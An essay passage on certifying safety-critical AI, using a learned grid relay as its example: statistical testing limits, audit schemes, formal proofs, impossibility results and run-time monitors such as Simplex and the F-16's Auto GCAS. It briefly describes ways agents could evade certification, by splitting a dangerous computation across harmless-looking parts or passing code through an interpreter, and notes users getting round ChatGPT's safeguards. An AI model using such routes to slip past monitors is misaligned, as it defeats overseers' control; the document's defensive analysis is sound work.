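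Butler and Finelli also asked whether a program's debugging history could replace some of this testing. The failure rate usually falls as developers fix bugs, and a statistical model can extend the trend. In one experimental program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, developers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the pass mark, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

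Data on large IBM systems, which Littlewood reproduces, help to explain this. About a third of the faults were so rare that each would cause a failure only once in 5,000 years of operation. Debugging tends to remove the frequent faults first, so the remaining ones take longer to find, and fixing them improves the program less.

Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, also writing in 1993, asked what an observer can conclude from a long run without failure. Suppose the observer begins by treating every failure rate as equally likely. After t0 hours without a failure, the chance that the software survives another t hours is t0/(t0 + t). As Littlewood later summarized it, a program that has run for t0 hours without failure has only an even chance of completing t0 more. Even odds on a billion failure-free hours therefore require a billion failure-free hours first. More modest claims also require long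 tests. For 99% confidence that the average time to failure is at least 10,000 hours, or about 14 months, testers need about 46,000 hours without a failure.

When two separately written programs run side by side, their failure rates cannot simply be multiplied, because experiments have found that such programs do not fail independently. If they did, two programs that each failed once in 10,000 demands would fail together only once in 100 million. Littlewood gives two reasons for the dependence: designers tend to make similar mistakes, and some inputs are harder than others for any program.

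Butler and Finelli found one favourable case, a system that rarely receives inputs but is quick to test. If it receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the test time needed to meet their pass mark falls from more than a million years to 1.32 years. They warned that systems that rarely receive inputs usually take longer to process each one, and that testers also need time to check each answer. Still, a relay's trip function is close to this case, because real faults are rare and a simulator can produce them quickly.

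The safety case for the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England changed when the evidence for its reactor protection software fell short of the original pass mark, 10^-4 failures per demand. The software's tests were not statistically representative of real demands, and automated tools could not analyse some of its 100,000 lines of code. According to Littlewood, the experts agreed that the evidence supported 10^-3 but not 10^-4, and a re-examination of the whole plant's safety then found that 10^-3 was enough. After licensing, engineers ran a statistical test on the scale that 10^-4 requires, about 46,000 demands at 99% confidence.

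Accepting 10^-3 was defensible because the plant also had a much simpler hard-wired backup. Regulators would set a bad precedent for a mandate if they relaxed the pass mark whenever a developer had trouble meeting it.

### A proposed pass mark for neural networks

Levy and Perl want to apply aviation's numerical approach to neural networks. In the first stage of their scheme, a public authority sets an acceptable failure rate and the range of inputs over which the software must meet it. They compare choosing the rate to setting a speed limit, which means accepting some accidents in return for mobility. In the second stage, the developer samples inputs from that range and calculates an upper bound on the software's failure rate. The system passes if this bound is no higher than the acceptable rate.

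Separating the two stages is the most useful part of the proposal because it stops developers from choosing a pass mark that their product happens to meet. Levy and Perl say that no major jurisdiction has yet set such rates for high-risk AI.

The example is an emergency-braking system that uses a neural network to detect pedestrians in camera images. The authority sets the pass mark at 10^-9 failures per operating hour. It divides this allowance among three causes of poor images (glare, lens scratches and electronic noise from an ageing sensor), based partly on how often each occurs.

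The developer then collects images in which the network has correctly detected a pedestrian. For each image, the RoMA method makes many slightly altered copies and records the network's confidence score for the leading wrong answer. It checks whether these scores follow a bell curve, rescales them if they don't, and uses the curve to estimate the chance that an alteration would produce a wrong answer. A second tool, gRoMA, averages the estimates over all the images and adds a margin of error using Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average.

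Levy and Perl call the braking case a proof of concept. They report no measured failure rate for a braking system, and they acknowledge that full validation would require a real, deployed system.

They do point out that a developer can use Hoeffding's inequality to work out the number of samples in advance. The result for their own mark is discouraging. The figures that follow are arithmetic from their inputs, not results from their paper. Even if the average failure estimate over n images is zero, the inequality gives 99% confidence in a failure rate below p only when

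n ≥ ln(1/0.01) / (2p²)

For p = 10^-9, n is about 2.3 × 10^18 images. The simpler formula requires about 4.6 × 10^9 failure-free tests, 500 million times fewer. A computer checking a million images a second would need 77 minutes for the smaller number and about 73,000 years for the larger.

The gap arises because Hoeffding's inequality does not use the fact that failures are rare. Levy and Perl admit that it is very conservative and could lead developers to abandon models that are safe enough. Statisticians have tighter bounds that would bring the number back into the billions.

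RoMA's bell curve is harder to fix. A probability of 10^-9 lies about six standard deviations from the average, and a sample of a few thousand altered images will almost certainly contain none that far out. The estimate therefore depends on the curve keeping its shape beyond the observed data. In one check of RoMA on a language model, the estimate was 94.44% and the exact answer was 94.61%. That error of 0.17 percentage points is small in that setting, but it is 1.7 million times as large as a probability of 10^-9.

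For language models, the scores often don't follow a bell curve when the alterations are typing errors, and the formal guarantee then no longer holds. Levy and Perl suggest redefining the range of inputs until the curve fits, for example by substituting words of similar meaning instead of single letters. A regulator should be wary of this, because users will still make typing errors even if the test leaves them out.

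The braking test also starts only from images that the network gets right, so it leaves out pedestrians the network misses even in a clear picture. The pass mark is a rate per hour, but the method measures a probability per image. A camera that takes ten images a second takes 36,000 an hour, so if any error counted as a failure, the error rate per image would have to be about 3 × 10^-14 to meet the mark.

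### When inputs are new or hostile

All these calculations assume that each kind of input turns up as often in the tests as in real use. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that this match must be exact. They describe software with a maintenance mode that only a special combination of inputs can open. Its records might show years of operation without a failure because no ordinary user ever entered the combination. If a new customer's equipment occasionally sends it, the software will fail when it does, and the customer could not have predicted this from the records.

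Testers can also overlook a condition altogether. In another example from the same source, a developer assured assessors that its software did not depend on GPS signals. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working as intended.

Changes in the surroundings, such as new solar farms near a substation, can therefore invalidate a failure rate even if the software stays the same. The certificate needs to state the operational domain, meaning the conditions of use for which the relay was tested, and someone has to notice when the grid no longer matches those conditions.

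Hostile inputs are a more serious problem, because an attacker chooses them. Suppose a learned relay fails on one in a billion of the current patterns it might receive. Ordinary faults would almost never produce such a pattern, so certifying the relay would be justified. But an attacker who found one and could feed it to the relay would make it fail every time. The amateur who beat superhuman Go programs exploited the same kind of weakness.

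Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023) argue in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* that random samples from normal use cannot measure the risk from deliberate attacks, since hostile inputs usually come from outside normal use. RoMA's certificate also excludes deliberate attacks. Nessler and colleagues see the same difficulty with chatbots, because testers can measure a chatbot's responses to typical first prompts, but a user who keeps rephrasing a request to get a forbidden answer is in effect an attacker.

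A mandate should require testers to search for weaknesses as an attacker would. But if they find none, they still can't report a failure rate, because the result depends on how skilled they were and how long they looked. Where the requirement is precise and the software is simple enough, a proof can show that the software meets the requirement for every input in a stated range, including those an attacker might choose.

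### The TÜV Austria scheme

TÜV Austria, a testing and certification company, has been developing an audit scheme for machine learning with Johannes Kepler University Linz since 2019. According to Nessler and colleagues, the scheme's three main requirements are a precise definition of the application domain, minimum performance levels derived from a risk analysis, and a statistical test on independent random samples from the domain.

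The definition must be clear enough for an outsider to draw the samples. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of software that looks for scratches on painted metal parts, of which 80% are blue and 20% red. If the tester picks parts at random, the software can score 80% while getting every red part wrong. If the tester picks equal numbers of each colour, a score of 80% means that the software gets at least 60% of the red parts right. A buyer who sees only the score cannot tell how the parts were picked. A certifier would face the same choice with rare types of grid fault, because a random sample might include very few of them.

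The test is a version of the failure-free calculation that allows some errors. In another example, software must be right more than 90% of the time, and it gets 94% of the samples right. With 100 samples, this result is not enough for 95% confidence that the software meets the requirement, because software that was right only 90% of the time would do at least as well in about 12% of such tests. With 200 samples, that figure falls to about 3%, and the software passes.

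The samples must also be new to the developer. Nessler and colleagues reject fixed test sets for certification because information about them would eventually leak into training. Schweighofer and colleagues describe how this kind of leak misled researchers who trained a network to detect pneumonia. The researchers randomly divided 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients into training and validation data, so images of the same patients appeared in both. The network had learned to recognise features of individual patients, and it performed worse once each patient's images were kept in only one of the two sets. If a regulator published a standard set of simulated faults, relay manufacturers could similarly pass by training their relays on those faults.

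Repeated attempts also weaken a test. If a developer submits 20 versions that each fall just short of the mark, and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The standard correction is to divide the permitted error by the number of attempts. Schweighofer and colleagues recommend this when several tests use the same data. For 20 attempts, it would only double the number of failure-free tests required, from about 3/p to 6/p. Making sure that a certifier learns about attempts that failed elsewhere is harder.

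The scheme's auditors also check how a system detects data from outside its domain and whether it has suitable defences against hostile inputs. These checks are sensible, but the measured performance still does not apply to either kind of input.

The scheme is less convincing on who sets the pass mark. Schweighofer and colleagues derive the minimum requirements from the business case, legal duties and a risk analysis. They would let the required confidence depend on how much remaining risk the developers are willing to bear. Under a mandate, the regulator should decide how much remaining risk is acceptable, because the people who depend on the relay bear most of it.

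In *Requirements and Proposed Solutions for the Assessment of AI Systems* (2023), TÜV AUSTRIA says it has successfully verified the method on industrial applications, driver-assistance systems and medical diagnostic systems. The company sells certification, so independent results would be more persuasive. *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (Winter, Eder and colleagues, 2021) contains the first version of the audit catalogue and a reviewer's comment that it was still limited to low-criticality uses and to supervised learning, in which a model trains on examples with known answers. The catalogue has since grown, but better sampling does not reduce the number of samples that a strict pass mark requires, so a learned relay with a mark of 10^-9 would still need 3 billion failure-free tests.

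## Proving software safe when testing cannot settle it

A proof can cover every input in a stated range, even when there are too many to test. Suppose a relay decides whether to trip from its last four current readings, each a 16-bit number. There are 2^64 possible combinations of readings, about 1.8 × 10^19, and a computer that tried a million a second would need about 585,000 years to finish. An engineer can prove in a few lines that a simple relay program is correct for all of them.

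### How the proof works

The engineer starts with a specification. For this relay, it could require the trip signal to be on exactly when the last four readings were all above the limit.

The program keeps a counter, which starts at zero. Every millisecond it takes a reading, adds one to the counter if the reading is above the limit, and resets the counter to zero if it isn't. It turns on the trip signal whenever the counter is at least four.

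The proof uses the claim that after every reading, the counter equals the number of high readings in a row up to that point. This is true at the start, when both numbers are zero. If it is true after one reading, it is also true after the next, because a high reading adds one to both numbers and a low reading sets both to zero. The claim is therefore always true, so the counter is at least four exactly when the last four readings were high.

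However, the argument assumes that the counter can grow without limit, so the engineer also needs a model of the machine. On a chip that gives the counter eight bits, adding one to 255 produces zero. If the breaker jammed and the fault lasted 256 milliseconds, the relay would drop its trip signal for four milliseconds, contrary to the specification. A laboratory would miss this error if its simulated faults all ended within a tenth of a second. An engineer working from an accurate model of the chip would find that the proof fails at 255, and could fix the program by making it stop counting at four.

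For longer programs, engineers write proofs in a formal language, in which every step must follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule, and a separate program, the checker, confirms that each step does. Tegmark and Omohundro cite MetaMath, a system for formal mathematics whose checker is only 300 lines of Python. The number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with their length, but the time to check one grows only in proportion to its length. A certifier could read the whole checker and run it on its own computer.

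### The seL4 kernel

The best-known large proof is of seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls which programs may use which memory and devices. A relay could use a microkernel to separate the code that trips the breaker from the code that handles network messages.

Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2009) presented what they believed to be the first formal proof that a complete, general-purpose kernel does what its specification requires. As *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) explains, the proof connects an abstract specification, a more detailed executable specification, and the C code. The team proved that each lower layer never does anything that the layer above it forbids.

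The kernel has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly. The proof has about 200,000 lines, according to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel. The project took about 25 person-years. Roughly half of this went into verifying the kernel, and most of the rest into verification tools and libraries.

Keeping a proof up to date also takes a lot of work. Re-verifying the kernel after the team added one feature took about a person-year, according to *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026). That paper also cites a study suggesting that proofs grow with the square of the size of the statement they prove, so doubling the statement would roughly quadruple the proof. A mandate that required proof would therefore favour small programs that seldom change, so it would suit a relay better than most software.

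The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler, the assembly code and the hardware were correct. Trustworthy Systems reports that the team has since proved that the specification implies strong security properties, and that the compiled program matches the C code. Users on supported processors therefore no longer have to trust the compiler. But seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists parts that could still contain faults: the handwritten assembly, the code that starts the kernel, and the handling of the processor's caches and address tables. People have reviewed these parts by hand.

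Independent testing provides evidence that proofs remove bugs in practice. CompCert is a compiler with a proof that it translates C programs correctly. Researchers used about six years of processor time testing it with Csmith, which generates random test programs. They reported, in a passage quoted on the seL4 website, that as of early 2011 CompCert's development version was the only compiler they had tested in which Csmith could find no wrong-code errors.

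### AI as the author of proofs

A requirement that took 25 person-years of work to meet for one small kernel would have shut out most manufacturers. AI has started to reduce this work. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes a proof of xv6, a small teaching operating system, down to the bytes of the compiled kernel. The kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly, and the proof took 102 days from the first idea.

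The researchers relied heavily on AI agents to write the proof. It has about 1.6 million lines, or roughly 240 for each line of the kernel, compared with 23 for seL4, although the xv6 proof also covers user programs and more of the hardware. The researchers didn't need to inspect the proof because the checker had validated it, but they had to plan the work, design the intermediate layers and write instructions to the agents that were about three times as long as their paper.

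*Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2025) uses the term "vericoding" for a process in which a person writes only the specification and an AI writes both the program and the proof that it meets the specification. It reports success rates of 82% in the programming language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. It also reports that when the AI only had to prove that an existing program met its specification, the success rate rose from 68% to 96% in a year.

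A certifier can tolerate a low success rate in writing proofs because the checker rejects invalid ones, and the applicant then has to try again.

### Why neural networks are harder

None of these proofs is about a neural network. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) reported an early success with networks in *Reluplex*. They examined 45 networks trained for ACAS Xu, a system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. Each network takes five numbers, including the distance and direction of the other aircraft, and scores five possible instructions, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right. They proved, for example, that the networks they checked for this rule never choose "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching.

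Each network has 300 hidden units. A unit adds up weighted numbers from the layer before and passes on the total if it is positive, or zero if it isn't. Once a solver fixes which units pass on a total and which pass on zero, the network reduces to a linear formula, and standard methods can quickly check whether any input breaks the rule. But 300 units have 2^300 such patterns, about 2 × 10^90. Katz and colleagues' solver delayed fixing each unit until it had to, which let it rule out huge numbers of patterns at once. It proved some rules, found inputs that broke others, and ran out of time on some searches.

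They also showed that the general problem is NP-complete. If someone supplies an input that breaks a rule, a computer can quickly confirm that it does. But a method that always found such inputs quickly would also give fast solutions to thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. In these puzzles, each variable is true or false, and each clause lists three conditions, of which at least one must hold. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false, so that "not x" is 1 − x. For conditions a, b and c, a single unit is enough to compute

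1 − max(0, 1 − (a + b + c))

Each clause equals 1 if at least one of its conditions holds and 0 if none does. Extra units keep each variable close to 0 or 1. Solving the puzzle means finding an input for which the network's output shows that every clause equals 1. Anyone who could always verify networks quickly could therefore solve every puzzle of this kind quickly.

NP-completeness describes the worst case, and many practical networks are easier to verify. Newer tools have verified image classifiers with millions of parameters, but usually for narrow properties. For example, a tool may prove that slight changes to the pixels of one particular picture can't change its label, but that proof doesn't cover other pictures.

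Besides the size of the network, the difficulty of a proof depends on how precisely engineers can specify the inputs it covers. The aircraft networks' inputs have a physical meaning, so an engineer can write "directly ahead and approaching" as a range of numbers. An emergency-braking network takes in pixels, and nobody can define the range of pixel values that shows a pedestrian, so a proof has no complete specification to start from. A learned relay is closer to the aircraft case because its inputs are currents and voltages. If a manufacturer kept the network to a few hundred units, it might well be feasible to prove that the relay follows some of its safety rules.

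### Making proof a condition of use

Tegmark and Omohundro divide the work into four tasks: discovering a good method, specifying what the program must do, writing the program, and proving that it meets the specification. They want AI to do all of these except the specification, which people would write with AI's help. They would also bar AI from writing the checker. Other rules, also with proofs, would govern how anyone could change the requirements, for example by a vote.

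This plan depends on getting knowledge out of neural networks and into ordinary code. Its proponents concede that an AI may need to be at least as capable as an AGI before it can convert all its knowledge into code, which some researchers think would be too late. Tegmark has since conjectured that more intelligent networks can export a larger share of their knowledge. Even if he is right, regulators would have to deal with many systems whose knowledge nobody had yet extracted.

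*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024), whose co-authors include Russell, Tegmark and Omohundro, proposed a broader framework. Developers of systems above some threshold of risk or capability would have to demonstrate a quantitative safety guarantee, produced using a world model, a safety specification and a verifier.

A world model is a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings. For the relay, it would include how current flows during a fault, how fast a transformer heats up and what solar farms add. The model should cover every future effect that matters to safety and, where possible, include too many effects rather than too few.

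The specification defines which effects are acceptable, such as a less than one-in-a-million chance per year that the transformer overheats. Ideally, the public would set this figure by collective deliberation. The verifier then produces a certificate that the system meets the specification according to the world model, and outsiders can audit that certificate.

The certificate could be an absolute proof, a proven upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate of that limit that becomes accurate as the computer does more work. A regulator should be careful about accepting an estimate, because it may still be too low when the developer stops the computer.

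Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't provide this kind of assurance. They note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its precautions within a day of release. They also point out that about a quarter of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. The bridge example is good evidence for modelling a system before building it but weaker evidence for formal proof, since bridge engineers mostly rely on calculations with generous safety margins.

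### ARIA changes course

In 2024, the British funding agency ARIA began a programme called Safeguarded AI to put these ideas into practice. It aimed to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical areas under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind a verifiable "gatekeeper" between the AI and the world.

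*Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, May 2026), the programme's revised thesis, gives two reasons for changing this plan. One is that frontier AI progressed faster than ARIA had expected. ARIA therefore moved £18 million set aside for fine-tuning AI models into general tools for mathematical modelling and proof. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, had already explained the decision in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). He would probably have chosen none of the teams applying to develop specialised AI, because he expected general models to gain many of the same abilities soon anyway.

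The other reason is that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA now wants to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. In 2025, Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and other infrastructure now connected over the internet.

Faster progress in AI helps the case for a proof requirement because it makes proofs cheaper, as the xv6 project suggests. The lack of international agreement is a serious problem for any worldwide rule on powerful models, but it matters less for the relay, because a country can require proofs for its own substations without other countries' agreement.

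Ammann writes that it may not be feasible to prove directly that a neural network controlling a power grid keeps the grid stable. The programme is therefore exploring neural certificates, which are easier to check than to find. An example is a Lyapunov function, which gives every state of the grid a number, a bit like its energy. If the number always falls until the grid reaches a stable state, the grid must settle there. Developers can train a second network to produce this number, but the checker still has to confirm that the number falls from every possible state, so large networks may remain difficult to verify.

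### What the impossibility results rule out

Some researchers argue that no amount of progress can make AI verifiable in general. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues base their argument on the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop.

No checker can determine, for every program, whether it would ever do harm, because such a checker would solve the halting problem. Given any program, we can build a second one that runs the first in isolation and takes a harmful action if the first stops. The second program does harm exactly when the first stops, so checking it for harm would determine whether the first stops.

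Rice's theorem, from 1953, states that no procedure can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a particular property, unless all programs have the property or none do. The theorem doesn't apply to a program's text, so a checker can still determine whether the text contains a certain instruction.

Two preprints from November 2026 apply these ideas to AI agents. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) considers a gatekeeper that must decide whether to run programs written by an AI. Anyone who watches a program break a prohibition can confirm that it did, but no set of checkable rules can certify every program that will never break one. One of his example programs searches for an even number above two that is not the sum of two primes, and takes the forbidden action if it finds one. The program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which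 mathematicians have been trying to prove since the eighteenth century.

Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, study agents made of a language model that can run programs on a computer. They prove that any certification method that never certifies an unsafe agent must also fail to certify some safe ones. They show that limits on memory and time make it possible in principle to determine whether an agent is safe, but the problem is still PSPACE-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Even a machine with one kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible states, a number with more than 2,400 digits.

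These results rule out a mandate that must accept every safe program and reject every unsafe one, but not a mandate that rejects any program its applicant cannot prove safe. The certifier doesn't need to settle Goldbach's conjecture, because a relay doesn't need to do number theory. Pérez-Acle makes the same point and cites Linux's eBPF verifier, which admits small extensions to the operating system's core only if it can prove them safe.

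Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that even in the best case, a small rate of error will remain in deciding whether a machine is harmful. This is true of a checker that must judge every program. A checker that may decline to certify programs it cannot prove safe can avoid certifying any that violate the specification, and its only errors are then failures to certify safe programs.

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that if a safety property of a finite computer has no proof, there must be a way to violate it. This is correct, but they take it too far, because the shortest proof could be too long for anyone to find. A regulator who refuses a relay that hasn't been proven safe is being careful, but the lack of a known proof doesn't show that the relay is dangerous.

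### The price of refusing safe systems

The loss from refusing to certify a system depends on how well it would have performed. Across 10,000 relays that each face one fault a year, a learned program that failed once in 10,000 faults instead of once in 1,000 would save about nine transformers a year. If its maker could not prove it safe, the mandate would keep it out of use and those transformers would be lost. Nobody could be sure of that loss, because the program's lower failure rate would also be unproven.

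Pérez-Acle measured how often simple checkers miss safe programs. He examined all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions in a small language, and his methods certified 98.2% of them for safety without error. A cruder check on small finite machines rejected any machine that contained the forbidden action. It accepted 71.9% of the safe machines with three states but only 47.3% of those with five. Such a check would be useless for relays, since every relay must be able to open the breaker.

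These programs are far simpler than commercial software, so the percentages don't predict how many products a mandate would block. Developers can also rewrite a blocked program to make it easier to prove safe.

Alfonseca and colleagues object that formal verification works only for restricted programs, while a superintelligence that helps with epidemics or climate change would need a general-purpose language and would have to take the state of the world as input. This is a strong argument against trying to prove a superintelligence safe, but a weaker one against a mandate for relays, because the superintelligence could stay outside the relay and help design a simple program that qualifies.

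Franco and Gershenson raise the more practical problem that agents may be safe separately but unsafe together. In their example, one agent sends a number and stops. Another runs a dangerous program if it receives that number, and otherwise does nothing. A certifier who examined each agent alone would find no danger.

A better specification would catch this by requiring the second agent to be safe whatever messages it receives. But they also show that agents can divide a dangerous computation so that no single part is dangerous. A certifier who looks only at the agents' programs would miss the danger. This would be less of a problem at the substation, because the agents could still open the breaker only through the relay, and the relay's proof could cover every command it might receive.

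They also warn that a list of approved tools is weak protection if it includes an interpreter, which runs whatever code it receives. An agent could then submit the dangerous program as data. A certified relay that accepted scripts as part of its settings would have the same flaw.

### When the specification is wrong

A relay proven to meet its specification can still be unsafe if the specification leaves something out. Tegmark and Omohundro say it is quite easy to specify that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials. But the attackers in Poland used default credentials, which the equipment accepted as valid. Equipment proven to meet this specification would still have let them in.

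World models can be wrong as well. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), doubts that provably safe AGI is feasible, partly because a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. New physics is unlikely to invalidate a proof about a relay, but new solar farms could if the world model left them out. Dalrymple and colleagues expect powerful AI itself to create unprecedented conditions, which they present as a weakness of testing. Those conditions would also be missing from a world model that nobody updated.

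The objection is strongest for broad specifications such as "never harm anyone". Dalrymple and colleagues accept that harm and causation are hard to define formally, but point to theoretical proposals for doing so. Franco and Gershenson think it is practically impossible to define danger mathematically. They note that people also disagree about what is dangerous. For example, Alice may consider a program safe if it damages only Bob.

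Defenders of formal verification reply that a proof greatly reduces how much people have to judge. Ammann writes that as AI produces more proofs, trust will concentrate in the specifications and assumptions, so people need to audit these carefully. In the CompCert compiler, for example, about 4,000 lines describe what programs mean in the languages it handles, and a reviewer can leave the 32,000 lines of proof to the checker. The xv6 researchers point out that their result depends on whether the theorem they proved is meaningful, and a person can assess that theorem without reading the 1.6 million lines of proof.

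Developers can also allow for uncertainty by requiring a system to be safe under several world models, including some with many solar farms and some with none. ARIA wants to add monitors that compare the world model with observations during operation and warn people when the two differ.

This is a good reply for the relay, because engineers have decades of experience with faults and can describe a correct trip in a few pages. Someone still has to notice what those pages leave out, which no proof checker can do. Nobody knows how to specify good advice from the control-room chatbot for every fault an engineer might describe. A rule that demanded proof would keep the chatbot out of the control room even if it gave better advice than the people working there.

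## Putting untestable AI behind a tested safety system

A mandate can let an unproven AI system perform a dangerous function if a small certified program checks the AI's commands and takes over before the machine leaves a safe range. Engineers call this run-time assurance. The certifier concentrates on the small program and the few actions it can take, and has much less need to understand the AI.

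The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and others developed in the 1990s to let factories and armed forces upgrade their software without risking an expensive failure. Sha set out the principle in a 2001 paper. Crenshaw (2008), whose thesis committee Sha chaired, describes it as a way of combining two algorithms so that a system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

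Sorting a list is a simple example. Suppose a company has a fast sorting program that nobody has verified and a slow one with a proof of correctness. A short checker tests whether the fast program's output is in order and contains the same items as the original list. If the output fails either test, the slow program sorts the list instead. The result is always correct, even if the fast program is faulty or malicious, because checking a sorted list is much easier than writing a good sorting program.

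According to Foo's summary, Sha argued in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* that reliability depends less on having different versions of a program than on having one simple, reliable core. This fits Littlewood's evidence that separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs. The hard-wired backup at Sizewell B was also valuable because it was simple.

### How the monitor decides

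Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, use a car driving towards a wall to explain the design. At each moment:

1. The unverified controller, which may be a neural network or a person, proposes a command, such as holding the current speed.
2. The monitor predicts where the car would be a moment later if it followed the command, and checks whether the backup could still stop it in time from there.
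3. If the backup could, the switch passes the command to the car unchanged.
4. If it couldn't, the switch ignores the command and gives control to the backup, which brakes as hard as possible.

The monitor has to look ahead because a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour hasn't crashed yet but can no longer avoid crashing. Engineers therefore define a safe set, which contains only the combinations of position and speed from which the backup can still prevent a crash. A car that starts in the safe set stays there, because the switch accepts a command only if the next position and speed are also in the set and otherwise uses the backup, which by definition keeps the car in the set.

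This argument is attractive for containment because it requires no assumptions about the controller. It holds whether the AI makes mistakes or is trying to hit the wall. Verifying the monitor does not get harder as the AI grows more complex, and the developer can update the AI without verifying the monitor again.

Hobbs and colleagues nevertheless say that run-time assurance should add to confidence in the controller, not replace it. The more often a controller needs the backup, the more often the backup will fail. If the backup fails once in 1,000 demands, it will fail about once in 1,000 years for a careful driver who needs it once a year, but between three and four times a year for an AI that needs it ten times a day.

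The backup doesn't always have to be simple. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces proving the backup safe in advance with checking its proposals during operation. The backup proposes a complete path to safety, which the monitor accepts only if it passes a check. If the next proposal fails, the machine follows the last path that passed. In one case study, neural networks prevented collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft even though the networks occasionally produced unsafe commands. The monitor still needs a correct model of the aircraft.

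### A braking example

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. The brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond to the monitor and then slow the car by 6 m/s every second. For speed v, delay t and braking rate a, the stopping distance is

v × t + v² / (2a) = 20 × 0.2 + 20² / (2 × 6) = 4 + 33.3 ≈ 37 m

The monitor must therefore act at least 37 metres before the obstacle. On a wet road that allows only 3 m/s², the distance is

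20 × 0.2 + 20² / (2 × 3) = 4 + 66.7 ≈ 71 m

A certificate based on the first figure does not hold on the wet road. If the monitor waits until the car is 37 metres from the obstacle to brake, the car will reach it at about 14 m/s, with half its original energy, even though the software did exactly what it did in the test. Even a formal proof of the monitor would not help if it assumed dry-road braking. Hobbs and colleagues warn that guarantees derived from a model are invalid when the real system differs significantly from it.

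The manufacturer could set the monitor to act at 71 metres on every road, but the monitor would then interrupt the AI much too early in dry weather. The car could measure the road's grip, but then the certifier would also have to examine the grip sensor. The remaining option is to restrict the certificate to dry roads, which requires some way to keep the car off wet ones.

The 37-metre figure also depends on the car holding a steady speed during the delay. If the AI were accelerating the car at 3 m/s² when the monitor acted, the car would need about 39 metres. The difference is small here, but the designer of a monitor for an untrusted AI should always assume the worst command the machine can carry out.

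### What the aviation standard requires

*Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), which the standards organisation ASTM wrote mainly for drones, turns this design into requirements. The designer must measure every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery. In the braking example, the 0.2 seconds would have to include the time the sensor takes to detect the obstacle and the time the monitor takes to decide.

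The standard also defines where the protection works. The designer identifies the conditions in which the monitor can detect trouble and those in which at least one backup can deal with it. The aircraft may rely on the system only in conditions that meet both requirements. If the monitor can detect an obstacle in fog but no backup can steer around it, fog is outside the certified range.

A safety assessment sets the level of assurance that the monitor, the switch, the backup and the input manager must all meet. The input manager checks incoming data before the monitor uses it. The unverified function doesn't have to meet the usual aviation standards. ASTM expects the approach to provide a way to approve functions that traditional methods cannot certify, and to reduce the work of recertifying an aircraft after the unverified function is upgraded. ASTM also tells designers not to use the monitor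 to make up for a badly designed function.

### The F-16's record

The US Air Force has used run-time assurance on F-16 fighters since 2014. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is meant to stop pilots from flying undamaged aircraft into the ground. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, such crashes cause 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. The pilot is the unverified controller, and the monitor compares the path of a possible recovery with a digital map of the terrain. At the last moment when recovery is still possible, the backup rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity.

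In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at almost nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, and states that the system can prevent 98% of these crashes. Both organisations helped develop the system, so they have an interest in the result. But the 2016 case is hard to dispute, because the Air Force released the cockpit video.

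Air Combat Command reports that, before the system entered service, testers recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 flights without a failure. If the tests were independent and matched real emergencies, they would support a failure rate below about one in 560 at 95% confidence. That level of assurance is excellent for rescuing a pilot who would otherwise die, but it would be far too weak for a system that had to save an airliner from its autopilot every day.

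The developers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions, because pilots would reject a system that kept interrupting them. In a 1995 study, test pilots flew towards the ground and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. The developers concluded from this that an automatic recovery should begin with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. One pilot said that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to turn the system off.

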